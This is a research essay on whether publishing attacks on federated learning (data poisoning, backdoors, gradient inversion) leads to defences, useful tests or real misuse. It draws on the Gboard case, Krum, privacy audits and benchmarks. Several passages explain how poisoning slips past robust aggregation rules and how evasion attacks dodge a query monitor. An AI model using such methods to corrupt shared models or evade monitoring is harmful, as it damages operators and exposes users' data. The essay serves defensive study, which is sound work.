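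A data strike avoids most of these problems, because strikers deceive nobody and put no false data into the model, but it is weaker. If 34 of the 100 drivers withdraw, the average of the remaining updates is still +1, so the model learns in the same direction from less data. A strike usually needs many people to do noticeable damage, and leaving does not erase what the model learned from them in earlier rounds. Strikers also need to be free to leave. Gboard users can turn federated learning off in the settings, but a driver who opted out of her company's model might lose her job. The case for protest poisoning is strongest for people in her position, provided the model does little for anyone except the company.

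## Whether published attacks lead to defences that are used

Authors who publish attacks usually expect defences to follow, and three of the four ethics statements discussed earlier list this as a benefit. Hospitals and phone users who rely on federated learning need those defences, although the protesting drivers might prefer that none follow.

To support the claim that published attacks lead to defences that are used, someone would have to identify a defence that stops a published attack and still works when an attacker adapts to it. A real federation would have to be using that defence, since describing it in a paper doesn't protect anyone. The federation would also have to have adopted it sooner than it would have without the attack paper. This last condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the attack had not been published.

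### The order of events

The main kinds of defence are older than the best-known attacks. *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, which introduced the search method of gradient inversion, was published in 2019, three years after Google researchers first proposed secure aggregation. According to Zhao and colleagues, published attacks had raised doubts about the privacy of federated learning by 2018.

| Year | Attacks and warnings | Defences |
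|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Google's footnote on gradients that reveal typed words | First version of secure aggregation; differentially private training of neural networks |
| 2017 | | Final version of secure aggregation; Krum, a robust aggregation rule; differentially private federated training (2017–18) |
| 2018 | *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* | |
| 2019 | *Deep Leakage from Gradients*; *A Little Is Enough*, an attack on robust aggregation | |
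| 2021 | Reconstruction by a malicious server | |
| 2022 | Recovery of text from Gboard updates (October) | First Gboard language model with a differential privacy guarantee (February) |
| 2023 | Reconstruction with the help of fake clients | First Gboard language model with both differential privacy and secure aggregation (June) |
| 2024 | | Google's design for a server that outsiders can check (April) |
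| 2026 | | Google's live test of a keyboard model trained on such a server (reported in September) |

The early privacy defences did not depend on outsiders publishing attacks, because the people who noticed the leak were already in a position to work on it. McMahan co-wrote both the 2016 footnote about typed words and the papers that proposed secure aggregation and differentially private training for federated language models.

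Differential privacy dates from 2006, ten years before federated learning. According to Suliman and Leith, the researchers who brought it into neural networks and then into federated learning were mainly worried about attackers who test whether a record was in the training data, not about a server that reconstructs the data. Krum grew out of research on distributed computing, where engineers had long designed systems to keep working when some machines fail or send false data.

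Fake clients have a similar history. Boenisch and colleagues demonstrated their attack in 2023, but the designers of secure aggregation had discussed the danger in 2016. In 2019 Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues warned in their survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, that a malicious server could simulate many devices, and listed protection against such a server among the field's challenges.

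Secure aggregation took almost seven years to get from the first paper to a language model in Gboard, at least partly because of the time and communication it required. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, reported that training with it was still "notably slower". Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, add that phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages, which limited its use. Another published attack would not have made the protocol any faster, although it might have persuaded Google to spend more on improving it.

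The dates in the table are only limited evidence about causes. An attack that came after a defence did not inspire it, but may have persuaded someone to repair or adopt it. A defence that came after an attack may already have been in development. For example, the table would look the same whether the attack on Gboard brought the launch of Google's June 2023 model forward by three years or had no effect on its date.

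Citations are weak evidence that a published attack led to a defence. Authors often cite an attack to illustrate a problem they were already working on, and a company may have legal or commercial reasons not to credit one. Researchers also share drafts and talk at workshops, so an attack can influence a defence before it is published. Better evidence would be an operator's internal records or, if those are unavailable, a public statement of why it changed its system.

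### Krum and the attacks on it

Robust aggregation is a clear example of attacks and defences developing in response to each other. With n clients, of whom at most m are malicious, the Krum rule mentioned earlier scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, then keeps only the update with the lowest score. It requires 2m + 2 < n, so with 20 clients it can tolerate up to eight malicious ones.

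An update of −20 among honest updates near +1 gets a very high score, and Krum discards it. The *A Little Is Enough* attack avoids this by sending updates close to the honest ones. According to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the attacker first trains normally on the clients it controls to estimate the average and standard deviation of the updates. It then sends the average, shifted by a fraction of the standard deviation.

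A simplified calculation shows why this can work against Krum. Suppose honest updates vary independently in each of d parameters, with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ², because both vary. The false update lies a fixed zσ from the average in every parameter, so its squared distance from an honest update is about (1 + z²)dσ². With z = 0.5 that is 1.25dσ², so the false update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, and Krum keeps it.

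Such a small shift can do real damage because honest updates often vary by much more than the size of their average. If the honest average for a parameter is +0.1 and σ is 1, the attacker sends 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the parameter moves the wrong way. Li and colleagues also describe attacks that start from Krum's formula and search for a harmful update that Krum would select.

Later defences combined several checks. FLAME, for example, groups updates by direction to find suspicious ones, caps the rest at the median size, and adds noise. Fenaux and colleagues used tailored backdoor attacks to break 13 defences, including Krum and FLAME.

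Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures by how far the malicious updates lie from the honest average. A filter catches distant updates but lets close ones through. Retraining on clean data removes the weak backdoors that close updates plant, but struggles with stronger ones. If a filter catches every update beyond a distance of 5 and retraining removes only backdoors planted from below 3, an attacker can succeed at 4. If retraining works up to 6, no gap is left. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that a good combination of the two can close the gap completely, which their experiments support but do not prove.

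One of Fenaux and colleagues' three successful combinations uses Krum as its filter, and another uses FLAME. They designed the new defence around the ways the old ones fail, so the attacks led directly to work on strengthening older rules. This is strong evidence that published attacks lead to further research on defences.

There is much less evidence that operators use the resulting defences. Xu and colleagues describe a cap on the size of each phone's update in Gboard, but no filter like Krum. Gboard needs the cap for differential privacy, and it also limits poisoning. Such filters also conflict with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. A hospital federation could use a filter more easily than Google, if its members were willing to let the server see their updates.

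### The attack on Google's keyboard

The Gboard case shows what happened after researchers attacked a model that people were using every day. In a short 2022 paper, *Gradient Information From Google GBoard NWP LSTM Is Sufficient to Reconstruct Words Typed*, Suliman and Leith recovered the words in a message from a simulated update. Their October paper, described earlier, also recovered the order of the words. It came with public code and the model extracted from the app, and did not mention warning Google first.

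Some people at Google probably knew about the attack anyway, because Suliman and Leith's work also appeared on a poster whose file name refers to a 2022 Google workshop on federated learning. The basic weakness was already known, as Suliman and Leith acknowledged by pointing to the 2016 footnote. Their contribution was to show how much of a message the server could recover from a real product's model. Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* tells users that federated learning does not send Google the text they type, but a phone's update could reveal most of it.

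In October 2022, according to the paper, Gboard did not use secure aggregation. Eight months later Google launched a language model for US English that did, and Xu and colleagues also report a Spanish one. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues, who announced the English model, cite the attack, although the timing makes the change look like a response to it. Google had also already adopted a more efficient version of the protocol from 2020 and used it to train several smaller models, so the work had a longer history.

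Zhang and colleagues say that differential privacy for the finished model came first because far more people can get hold of a published model than of the updates on Google's servers, and because internal access controls already protected the updates. The Dublin attack concerned the server itself, so it could have given Google a reason to change its priorities, but no public document shows that it did.

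Secure aggregation was also only a partial defence. In *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, Suliman, Leith and Halimi (2023) tried to recover words from the sum of many clients' updates. They found that secure aggregation gave no apparent extra protection when the model's final layer had a bias for each word, as Gboard's did.

The gradients described earlier explain why. For a single step of training, the gradient of a word's bias, summed over the group, is the model's expected count of the word minus the number of times people typed it. Suppose the expected count for a small group was 0.4 for "biopsy", and one person typed it once. The sum is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and the negative sign shows that somebody typed the word, but not who. In a group 100 times larger, the expected count would be 40. If people typed the word 38 times, the sum would be +2, and the sign would no longer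 show that anyone had typed it.

Large groups should therefore hide rare words better than small ones. Xu and colleagues required at least 6,500 phones in each round, and the simulations by Suliman and colleagues do not settle how much a sum of that size would reveal. Suliman and colleagues did find that after the bias was removed, which is an easy change, the attack became less effective as more clients joined the sum.

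Suliman and colleagues also intercepted a test phone's traffic. They found that messages about training carried identifiers that could be linked to the device, and that phones could send one kind of response to the server without aggregation. They did not show that Google had used the identifiers or these responses to read anyone's data. Coordinated disclosure suits faults like these because Google owns the software and can change it, but the paper mentions neither a report to Google nor a reply.

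### What operators run and why

By February 2024, all of Gboard's neural models for predicting the next word had differential privacy guarantees. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) reports more than 30 language models in over 15 countries, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. Google calls a guarantee reasonable at ε = 10 and strong at ε = 1, so the weakest guarantee did not meet the lower standard. At ε = 13.69, the guarantee allows one person's data to make a result up to about 880,000 times more likely, though the real effect may be far smaller.

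Published attacks played a small part in this history, as tests. Before Gboard had formal guarantees, Google researchers used a technique from earlier work on memorisation to check whether a model was repeating users' text.

In *Confidential Federated Computations* (April 2024), Eichner, Ramage and colleagues described the system that Google later used to train the keyboard model in its live test. They cite the Gboard attack and the 2021 attack by Boenisch and colleagues as evidence that a dishonest operator could learn a great deal from individual updates, but say that secure aggregation had already addressed this risk. Their stated reasons for a new design include secure aggregation's poor scalability, its loss of accuracy when combined with differential privacy, and its weakness against fake clients.

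The new design lets a phone check, before it uploads anything, that the server's program will add enough noise to protect the phone's owner even if every other client is fake. This addresses the attack that Boenisch and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, but Eichner and colleagues do not cite that paper. They explain the problem by citing a general warning about fake identities in computer networks, published in 2002.

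Google has since applied the technology beyond model training. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes a system for collecting statistics in which outsiders can inspect all the server software that affects privacy. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, extend this approach to studying how people use generative AI features on their phones.

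The clearest case of an operator citing published attacks as a reason for a defence concerns the hardware these systems run on. In 2024 Eichner and colleagues cited an attack on AMD's secure hardware, but their first version did not protect against attacks of that kind. Because such hardware can fail, they proposed adding cryptography later. In May 2026 Gascón and Raykova announced a system that adds it. They name two published attacks, SNPeek and TDXray, expect researchers to find more, and conclude that data should remain safe even if the hardware fails.

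In this system, phones encrypt their data so that the server can add up the encrypted values without reading them. Small groups of phones then help decrypt only the total, with noise added. An attacker who uses any flaw to break the secure hardware still finds no individual's data in readable form. Google is introducing the system for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content.

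This case is close to the evidence needed to support the claim. The defence responds to the attacks, does not depend on the attacker using a known method, and is entering use. Two Google documents written two years apart give the same reason for it. But the attacks were on computer chips, and the system collects statistics instead of training models. The case is therefore better evidence for publishing attacks on the components that federated learning relies on than for publishing another way to poison an average.

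Much less is public about Apple's system. According to Eichner and colleagues, it encrypts updates with keys that last for only one round, combines them in memory and applies differential privacy. Their account relies on a paper Apple published in 2021, so Apple may have changed the system since. They also say that Apple has not released the code for either the phones or the server. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether the system resists a particular attack, or whether a published attack ever led Apple to change it.

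### Are researchers defending against the wrong attackers?

Published attacks might even hold back useful defences. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue this about evasion attacks, which alter an input, such as a photograph, so that a trained model misclassifies it. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, they say that after a decade of research, attacks keep multiplying while progress on defences has stalled.

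They blame a double standard. Attack papers may assume that the attacker knows the model in detail or can query it without limit, but reviewers expect a defence to survive any such attacker, including ones who design new attacks after the defence is published. Researchers respond by trying to make the model itself almost perfect, and neglect simpler protections around it, such as monitoring who uses it. All 31 evasion defences in a toolkit from IBM, where some of these researchers work, either modified the model or filtered its inputs.

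One example from Eykholt and colleagues is an attack on software that detects hospital staff reading records they should not see. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the detection model and at least 30% of the hospital's record requests, or nearly 25,000 a week. They estimate that a doctor would directly observe about 140. Someone in the IT department might know enough, but could probably bypass the software.

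They also tested a simple defence, a monitor that checked for similar images among the last 50 queries, since an evasion attack usually sends the model many slightly different versions of one image. A standard attack succeeded against a hardened model in all 100 trials without the monitor, but with it succeeded before detection in only seven. Attackers who hid their queries among ordinary ones did better, succeeding 25 times when they waited 35 rounds between attempts and almost always when they waited longer. But this took time and extra queries, and they had to guess how far back the monitor checked.

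Eykholt and colleagues do not test federated learning, but they say they are also critical of other published threats, and their criticism fits some poisoning papers well. Fenaux and colleagues test a federation in which four of the 20 clients are malicious. Those could be four dishonest banks, but the same share of Gboard's US English population, which Xu and colleagues estimate at 13 million devices, would be 2.6 million phones. Google also checks that updates come from genuine devices, a step many poisoning papers leave out. A researcher who designs a rule to withstand 20% malicious phones may be giving up accuracy to stop an attack that better device checks would prevent.

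The criticism applies less well to gradient inversion by a server. The ordinary protocol sends updates to the server, so it is reasonable to assume that the server can read them. It is fair to ask whether Google's internal controls prevent misuse, but users cannot check those controls, and they are worried about the company that runs them.

The usual reply to complaints about unrealistic attackers is that a defence should be tested against the strongest attacker, a principle Fenaux and colleagues took from cryptography. Worst-case tests also show where a defence stops working, which designers need to know because real attackers may improve. In the monitoring experiment, for example, only the attackers who adapted to the monitor revealed how much it depended on the length of its memory.

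A worst-case assumption can also point to a practical problem, as fake clients show. A server that surrounds one phone with fake ones may have seemed far-fetched in 2016, but by 2024 Google's engineers considered the weakness serious enough to design around. Researchers might have missed it if they had studied only attacks that somebody had already carried out.

Eykholt and colleagues show that defences concentrate on the model, but they do not show that published attacks caused this. They do not count the practical defences that reviewers rejected or that researchers abandoned. Machine-learning researchers may prefer to work on models. The harm that Eykholt and colleagues describe comes mostly from how reviewers judge defences, and conferences could change that without discouraging anyone from publishing attacks.

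Some of their advice would also help people who write attack papers. They suggest asking what an attacker needs before the attack can begin, whether having those things would mean the system already had a more serious security problem, and whether existing measures would solve it. For a poisoning attack, the needs might include control of a certain number of devices and a server that doesn't check whether they are genuine. An operator could then see whether to change the aggregation rule or improve the checks.

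## Whether published attacks make good tests

An operator choosing a defence needs to know which ones work, and the usual way to find out is to attack them. Published attacks make this easier, but attacks are better for finding weaknesses than for showing that a system is safe.

### What a failed attack shows

An attack that recovers a patient's notes from an update shows that the update leaks. If the attack fails, the update may be safe, the tester may have tuned the attack badly, or a better attack may exist.

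Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, ran into this problem with a small model that finds objects in pictures. Gradient inversion searches for an image whose gradient matches the client's, but the measure of that match differed by only about 0.0000000001 between random noise and the true image. At the usual numerical precision, the search produced a uniform image, so the model looked safe. At double precision, it recovered faint but visible shapes, though only in a mode that clients would not normally use for training.

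Valadi and colleagues strengthened the attack so that its failures would be more informative. Many networks keep running averages of their internal values, and a client may send these back with its update. By default, each new average is nine-tenths the value the server sent out and one-tenth the client's own. Earlier attacks used this blend unchanged, but the server can recover the client's own value from it. If the server sent 2.0 and got back 2.3, the client's own value was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.

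They also built a check that takes little computing time and tests whether the search has any signal to guide it towards the true image. The check moves from noise towards the true image in small steps, and compares each step with ten random steps of the same size. If the random steps improve the match just as much, running the search for longer probably won't help. But the check cannot rule out a different kind of attack, such as one that starts from knowledge of what the client's pictures usually look like. On full-sized images, it also gave the same result for every model, including those that resisted the attack.

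### Privacy auditing

Differential privacy allows a more exact test, because it limits how well any attack can do. In a basic privacy audit, the tester trains some models with a particular record and others without it, then tries to tell which are which. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the record that the tester correctly identifies. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other models that the tester wrongly says contained it. If the training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, then:

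TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

This is the definition of differential privacy applied to one set of results, namely those that lead the tester to say the record was present. Rearranging it gives the smallest ε that is consistent with the attack:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the tester has a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1%, and δ is close to zero. Then ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. If the operator had promised an ε of 1, either the proof or the software is wrong. (The tester's "absent" answers give a second, weaker bound of ln(99/80), or about 0.2.) If the two rates are equal, the bound is ln 1 = 0. A bound of zero doesn't show that the system is safe, because ε is at least zero in every system, even one with no privacy protection.

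The tester also has to allow for sampling error. If the rates of 20% and 1% come from 100 models of each kind, the true value of the first could plausibly be as low as 12.7%, and that of the second as high as 5.4%. At 95% confidence, the audit then shows only that ε is at least 0.84. With 10,000 models of each kind, the bound rises to about 2.8.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit that found a serious bug in public software for a training method with a claimed ε of 0.21. The team trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits, and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled digit. Their attack only checked whether a model's error on that digit was below a threshold. It was for 4,922 of the models trained with the digit and 174 of those trained without it. Even with a very cautious allowance for sampling error,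 ε had to be above 2.79. The software was adding far too little noise, and its developers accepted the result and began to fix the software.

The audit could have disproved the claim with a thousand models, far fewer than it used, which would take about eight hours on one processor. But a failed attack would not have confirmed the claim, because differential privacy must hold for every possible record and the audit tested only one. The defence's public code mattered most here. The Google researchers wrote that their analysis would have been much more complicated without that code, whereas the attack itself only compared two numbers.

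An audit's result depends heavily on the strength of the attack. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) audited a federated method for producing artificial text. The server sends every client the same list of candidate texts, clients vote for those closest to their own, and the server sees only the totals, with noise added. The theoretical guarantee was an ε of 1.695. When the researchers looked for an ordinary user's votes in the totals, the audit gave a lower bound of about 0.25. They then invented a user whose records were random strings and added similar strings to the list, leaving the system otherwise unchanged. The bound rose to about 1.1, presumably because real users rarely voted for such strings, which made up only about 1% of the list. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) also reports bounds several times higher than those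 from earlier audits, achieved by designing better test records.

This matters because some companies want to replace guarantees with measurements. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) presents an open toolkit from Meta that turns published attacks into audits. It argues that worst-case guarantees are often too cautious and make models less useful, and that measuring leakage with attacks is more practical. In its example, a strong version of one attack gave an ε of 2.37, while a version that needed less compute gave 1.11. A company that ran only the second version would report less than half as much leakage, so a low audit result is a poor reason to leave out noise, though an audit can give a company good reason to add it.

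Training thousands of models also takes too much computation for large systems. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes how researchers instead planted many test records in a single training run. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes evidence that the bounds from these single-run audits may stay below the true ε.

Developers can find some errors without any attack. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, run a program on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers both times, and compare its intermediate values. If a step that should ignore the data gives different values, they have found a bug and know where it is, whereas an attack-based audit shows only that something is wrong. They checked 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Their method weakens the claim that testers need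 published attacks, but only for differential privacy, where a developer has stated in advance what each step should do.

### Adaptive attacks

Most robust aggregation rules have no proven bound that covers every possible attack, so a tester has to find the strongest attack available. Research on evasion attacks shows how easily testers get this wrong. In 2017 almost nobody who proposed a defence against evasion had tested it with an adaptive attack, though by 2020 nearly everybody had.

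In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether those tests were good enough by attacking 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. They got past all 13, and most of the defences gave no extra protection. The designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without redesigning the attack for their own. One defence, for example, made a network's output so erratic that gradients no longer showed an attacker how to change a picture. That stops attacks that follow gradients, but a small change that fools the network may still exist, and an attacker can look for it in another way.

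This complicates the argument from testing, because running published attacks unchanged had given researchers false confidence. Tramèr and colleagues partly blamed attack papers that present the final, successful attack without explaining how it was found, so they described their reasoning for each defence, starting with their first guesses. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the defences had already withstood. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", though they wrote this before AI agents could write and revise code on their own.

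Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all 13 defences they had attacked and offered to share code or examples. One team did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues then released all their code so that others could reproduce the results and re-evaluate the defences. They justified publication mainly as guidance on testing, which they hoped would help researchers build more robust models.

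Researchers who attack defences for federated learning could easily copy this form of coordinated disclosure. Although nobody owns averaging, each aggregation rule has designers who can usually be reached at an email address on their paper. They may not know which operators use their rule, but they can at least correct their claims about it.

### Two benchmarks

A benchmark runs many attacks against many defences under the same conditions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 poisoning attacks. They used two sets of small images and two training procedures, and gave the clients either similar or dissimilar data. This made 2,040 combinations.

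Two of the crudest attacks, sending random noise and reversing the direction of an honest update, were among the most damaging. On colour photographs, average accuracy across the defences was 71% with no attack and 50% when malicious clients sent noise. *A Little Is Enough*, the subtle attack described earlier, reduced it only to 70%, so a researcher who tested a defence on the photographs with this attack alone would have learned almost nothing about how well the defence worked. On handwritten digits, the same attack reduced accuracy from 95% to 58%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues think the attack has a setting that needs adjusting for each dataset.

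The defences were just as inconsistent. Krum did slightly worse than plain averaging against attacks meant to lower accuracy on the digits (58% versus 62%), but much better against backdoors on the same digits, where it cut the average success rate from 77% to 29%. Almost no defence was robust when clients had dissimilar data, as hospitals with different kinds of patients would.

FLAME was one of the best defences against backdoors in these tests, yet Fenaux and colleagues broke it with an attack tailored to it. A good score means that a defence resisted a fixed list of attacks, most of them not tailored to it. A bad score is more informative, since an operator can rule out a defence that fails against random noise.

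The benchmark is a tool for researchers, and a hospital would have to add the kind of data it uses before it could learn much about its model from the results. The code is public. A short ethics statement affirms that the research is ethical but does not mention misuse.

*FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023) instead builds attacks and defences into FedML, a software library for running federated learning. The benchmark includes both reconstruction and poisoning attacks, and works with large language models. FedML users can switch on an attack with a few lines in a settings file, so the benchmark is better suited to testing a system that an operator plans to run.

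Han and colleagues found nearly all existing defences impractical because they reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking, which is most of the time. An operator needs to know about this loss of accuracy as much as how often a defence stops an attack. They propose a defence that acts only after detecting an attack, but it then depends on the detector, which also needs testing against attacks adapted to evade it.

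### LeakPro

LeakPro is an open tool for measuring how much private data a machine-learning system leaks. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, led the group of Swedish companies, research institutes and healthcare providers that developed it. According to AI Sweden's *LeakPro enables collaboration around sensitive data*, the tool grew out of a project on federated learning in healthcare. Sweden's privacy regulator had concluded that nobody could assess how likely a trained model was to leak its training data, so the models themselves had to count as personal data.

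LeakPro tests finished models, updates sent during federated learning, and synthetic data. AI Sweden's *LeakPro 1* explains that the developers collected the best published attacks and made them "accessible to non-experts". According to the project's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, LeakPro automatically adjusts the settings of some attacks and puts the results in a report for managers and lawyers. It also gives the simulated attacker more background information than a real one would usually have, to allow for stronger attacks in future. This makes a failed attack more reassuring, but a method that nobody has invented yet could still succeed.

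Valadi and colleagues, whose attack code is part of LeakPro, found that most of the modern image models they tested resisted reconstruction. Several of the researchers work at Scaleout, which provides federated-learning software and so benefits if customers think leaks are unlikely. Outsiders can check the result because the code is public, which is a good argument for releasing it.

There is some evidence that the tool is used in practice. *LEAKPRO*, a page by the project's members on the website of Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, reports that one partner, Scaleout, includes the tool in what it offers customers. Another partner, Syndata, has reportedly used it with the privacy regulator. The drug company AstraZeneca, Sahlgrenska University Hospital and the regional authority of Halland supplied use cases. All the named users are partners in the project or work with one, so it is hard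 to tell how many other organisations use it.

LeakPro's project manager, Fazeleh Hoseini, points out in AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2 expands successful AI privacy assessment tool* (2026) that an attack's probability of success does not show how serious the consequences would be. A 5% chance of exposing one patient's age is much less serious than a 5% chance of exposing a whole ward's diagnoses. The project's second phase, which AI Sweden says will run until November 2027, is meant to measure harm as well.

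### Who should have the code

All the attack-based tests above need working code, and attackers who cannot write their own need it too. LeakPro's automatic tuning helps a hospital with no security staff, but it could also help a server operator who has no security staff and is curious about clients' data.

The danger of publishing attack code depends on the kind of attack. Code for a privacy audit is of little use to a criminal, because the audit usually requires planting a known record or training the model many times with and without it, and people who can do that often have the data already. FedSecurity simulates false updates by altering honest ones after they reach the server, so a dishonest client would have to rewrite that code to use it. Its code for corrupting training data runs on the client, but a client can mislabel its own data without help. The reconstruction attacks are more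 worrying, because FedSecurity runs them on the server, where a curious operator would need to run them. An operator who uses FedML to serve other organisations may be able to turn on such an attack with a setting.

Restricted access would work for some testers. A university group could apply for the code, and a hospital consortium could hire an auditor who already had it. Either could probably wait a few weeks. A central service that ran the attacks for testers would be harder to make work. Hospitals would have to send it real updates, exposing the data they were trying to protect, or updates made from artificial data, which might leak more or less than real ones. The service would also be poorly suited to adaptive attacks, because the tester has to be able to change the attack.

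Restrictions would be most likely to shut out those without an institution to vouch for them, such as a student, a two-person company or a clinic in a country with no equivalent of AI Sweden. AI Sweden gives this as a reason for openness, saying it wants risk assessment to be available to everyone "from startups to authorities". Restrictions could also shut out an operator's critics. Suliman and Leith didn't need permission to test Google's keyboard, but if a committee of large operators had controlled access, they might have had to explain to Google why they wanted to attack its product.

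Restrictions would make little difference to people who can write an attack themselves. For those who cannot, a gatekeeper would have to tell testers from abusers, which is difficult when an applicant runs a server and says they want to test it.

It is also too late to restrict many of the attacks in these tools. FedSecurity includes *Deep Leakage from Gradients* and the attack by Geiping and colleagues, and the code for both has been public for years. It makes more sense to restrict a new reconstruction attack that has no practical defence, and only for a limited time. Testers could still run the older attacks in the meantime, and if one succeeded, they would know that their system leaked data without needing the new attack.

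## Whether real attackers could use the published attacks

Restricting publication of an attack only helps if someone could otherwise use it, and using it takes more than knowing the method. To poison a model, an attacker needs control of some clients. To reconstruct data, they need a client's updates, or at least the models from before and after a round of training. Attack papers usually assume that the attacker has this control or access. Several groups have asked how hard it would be to get, and whether the attacks still work when training resembles what companies and hospitals do.

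### Attacks that leave few traces

Documented attacks on working federations would be the most direct evidence of misuse. But a lack of reports would prove little, because victims can't see gradient inversion happening, whether the attacker is a server or another client.

Poisoning makes a model worse, but the operator may not notice. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model for reading handwritten characters that would be 85% accurate without poisoning and is 78% to 82% accurate with it. The operator has no unpoisoned model to compare it with and may assume that 82% is the best the data allow, so a competitor could profit from the lower accuracy for years.

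*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that reported real cases of poisoning and evasion. Those cases concern AI systems in general, so they do not show that anyone has attacked a federated learning system.

### The cost of poisoning a phone model

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, compared the assumptions in papers on poisoning attacks with the conditions in commercial systems. They looked at attacks that try to make a model less accurate on all inputs. The leading ones assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of the clients. For a keyboard with about a billion installations, that would be up to about 250 million phones.

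"Back to the Drawing Board" (2022) puts the realistic maximum at 0.01% of clients for attackers who write false updates, because they have to break into each phone they use. It allows 0.1% for attackers who only feed false data to unmodified software. These limits come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones.

Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, which would come to $2.5 million for 100,000 phones and $6.25 billion for 250 million (25%). The attacker could also rent access to a network of hijacked phones or hide malicious code in a popular app. They would have to get past malware scanners and Android's device checks, and might need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working whenever the app changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that engineers with this much control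 over people's phones could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

They then built stronger attacks than those already published and tested them at these more realistic sizes. To poison with false data, they mislabelled training examples, using enough of them to do damage but not so many that the aggregation rule would reject the update. To poison with false updates, they trained the model to make larger errors, then scaled the result to fit within the rule. When the server used a plain average, the model's accuracy was:

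| Data | No attack | False data from 0.1% of clients | False updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. Their results for false data support this, but false updates cut accuracy on handwriting by ten percentage points, and they describe a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service. If a server picks 50 clients a round, an attacker who controls 0.01% of all clients can expect to take part in only one round in 200 (50 × 0.0001 = 0.005). Such an attacker may therefore still do a lot of damage if nothing limits the size of an update.

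The evidence for simple defences is stronger. In tests where the server used a robust rule for combining updates, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. Capping the size of updates protected the model as well as more elaborate rules, and limiting how much data each client could contribute worked well against false data. Gboard caps updates and combines those from at least 6,500 phones in each round. An attacker with 0.01% of the phones could have fewer than one in an average round, and its capped update would be a tiny part of the total.

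Publishing another way to reduce the accuracy of a phone model therefore adds little risk if the server caps updates, because attackers would still not control enough phones. The experiments did not test backdoors, so this conclusion may not apply to them. A backdoor only has to change the model's behaviour on a few inputs, so it can succeed even if overall accuracy barely falls.

### Attackers who are already members

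Shejwalkar and colleagues found that false data had no effect in federations of hospitals or banks, even when the server simply averaged the members' updates. They also thought false updates were unlikely there, because the members sign contracts and professionals maintain their software. Simulations cannot test this second claim, because it depends on how institutions behave.

A contract deters attackers only if they expect the other members to trace the attack to them. A disgruntled employee might spoil a shared fraud model even if the bank would not risk its reputation to do so. In a federation of ten banks, one dishonest member is 10% of the clients, a thousand times the maximum share of hijacked phones that Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed for. The attacks by Fenaux and colleagues needed only a few malicious clients, and they show what could happen if contracts fail to deter an attacker.

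Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI about who could access their training data, their models and the models' outputs. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack on AI, including poisoning and backdoors. All six were possible against some of the systems, but researchers often assumed too much access. In many poisoning papers, for example, the attacker can alter a larger share of the training data than companies usually let outsiders touch.

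The survey is reassuring about outsiders, although Grosse and colleagues stress that some attacks need little access. It is less reassuring about members of a federation, because federated learning lets every client influence the training, which is access an ordinary company refuses to strangers. The sample may be unrepresentative, since the researchers recruited people through social media, professional groups and personal contacts. The six attacks in the survey did not include gradient inversion.

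### Tests of gradient inversion on images

A server's operator can attempt gradient inversion without hijacking anything, because the server already receives the clients' updates. The main uncertainty is whether the attack works on the models people use. Three reviews and a set of experiments suggest that it often fails on images.

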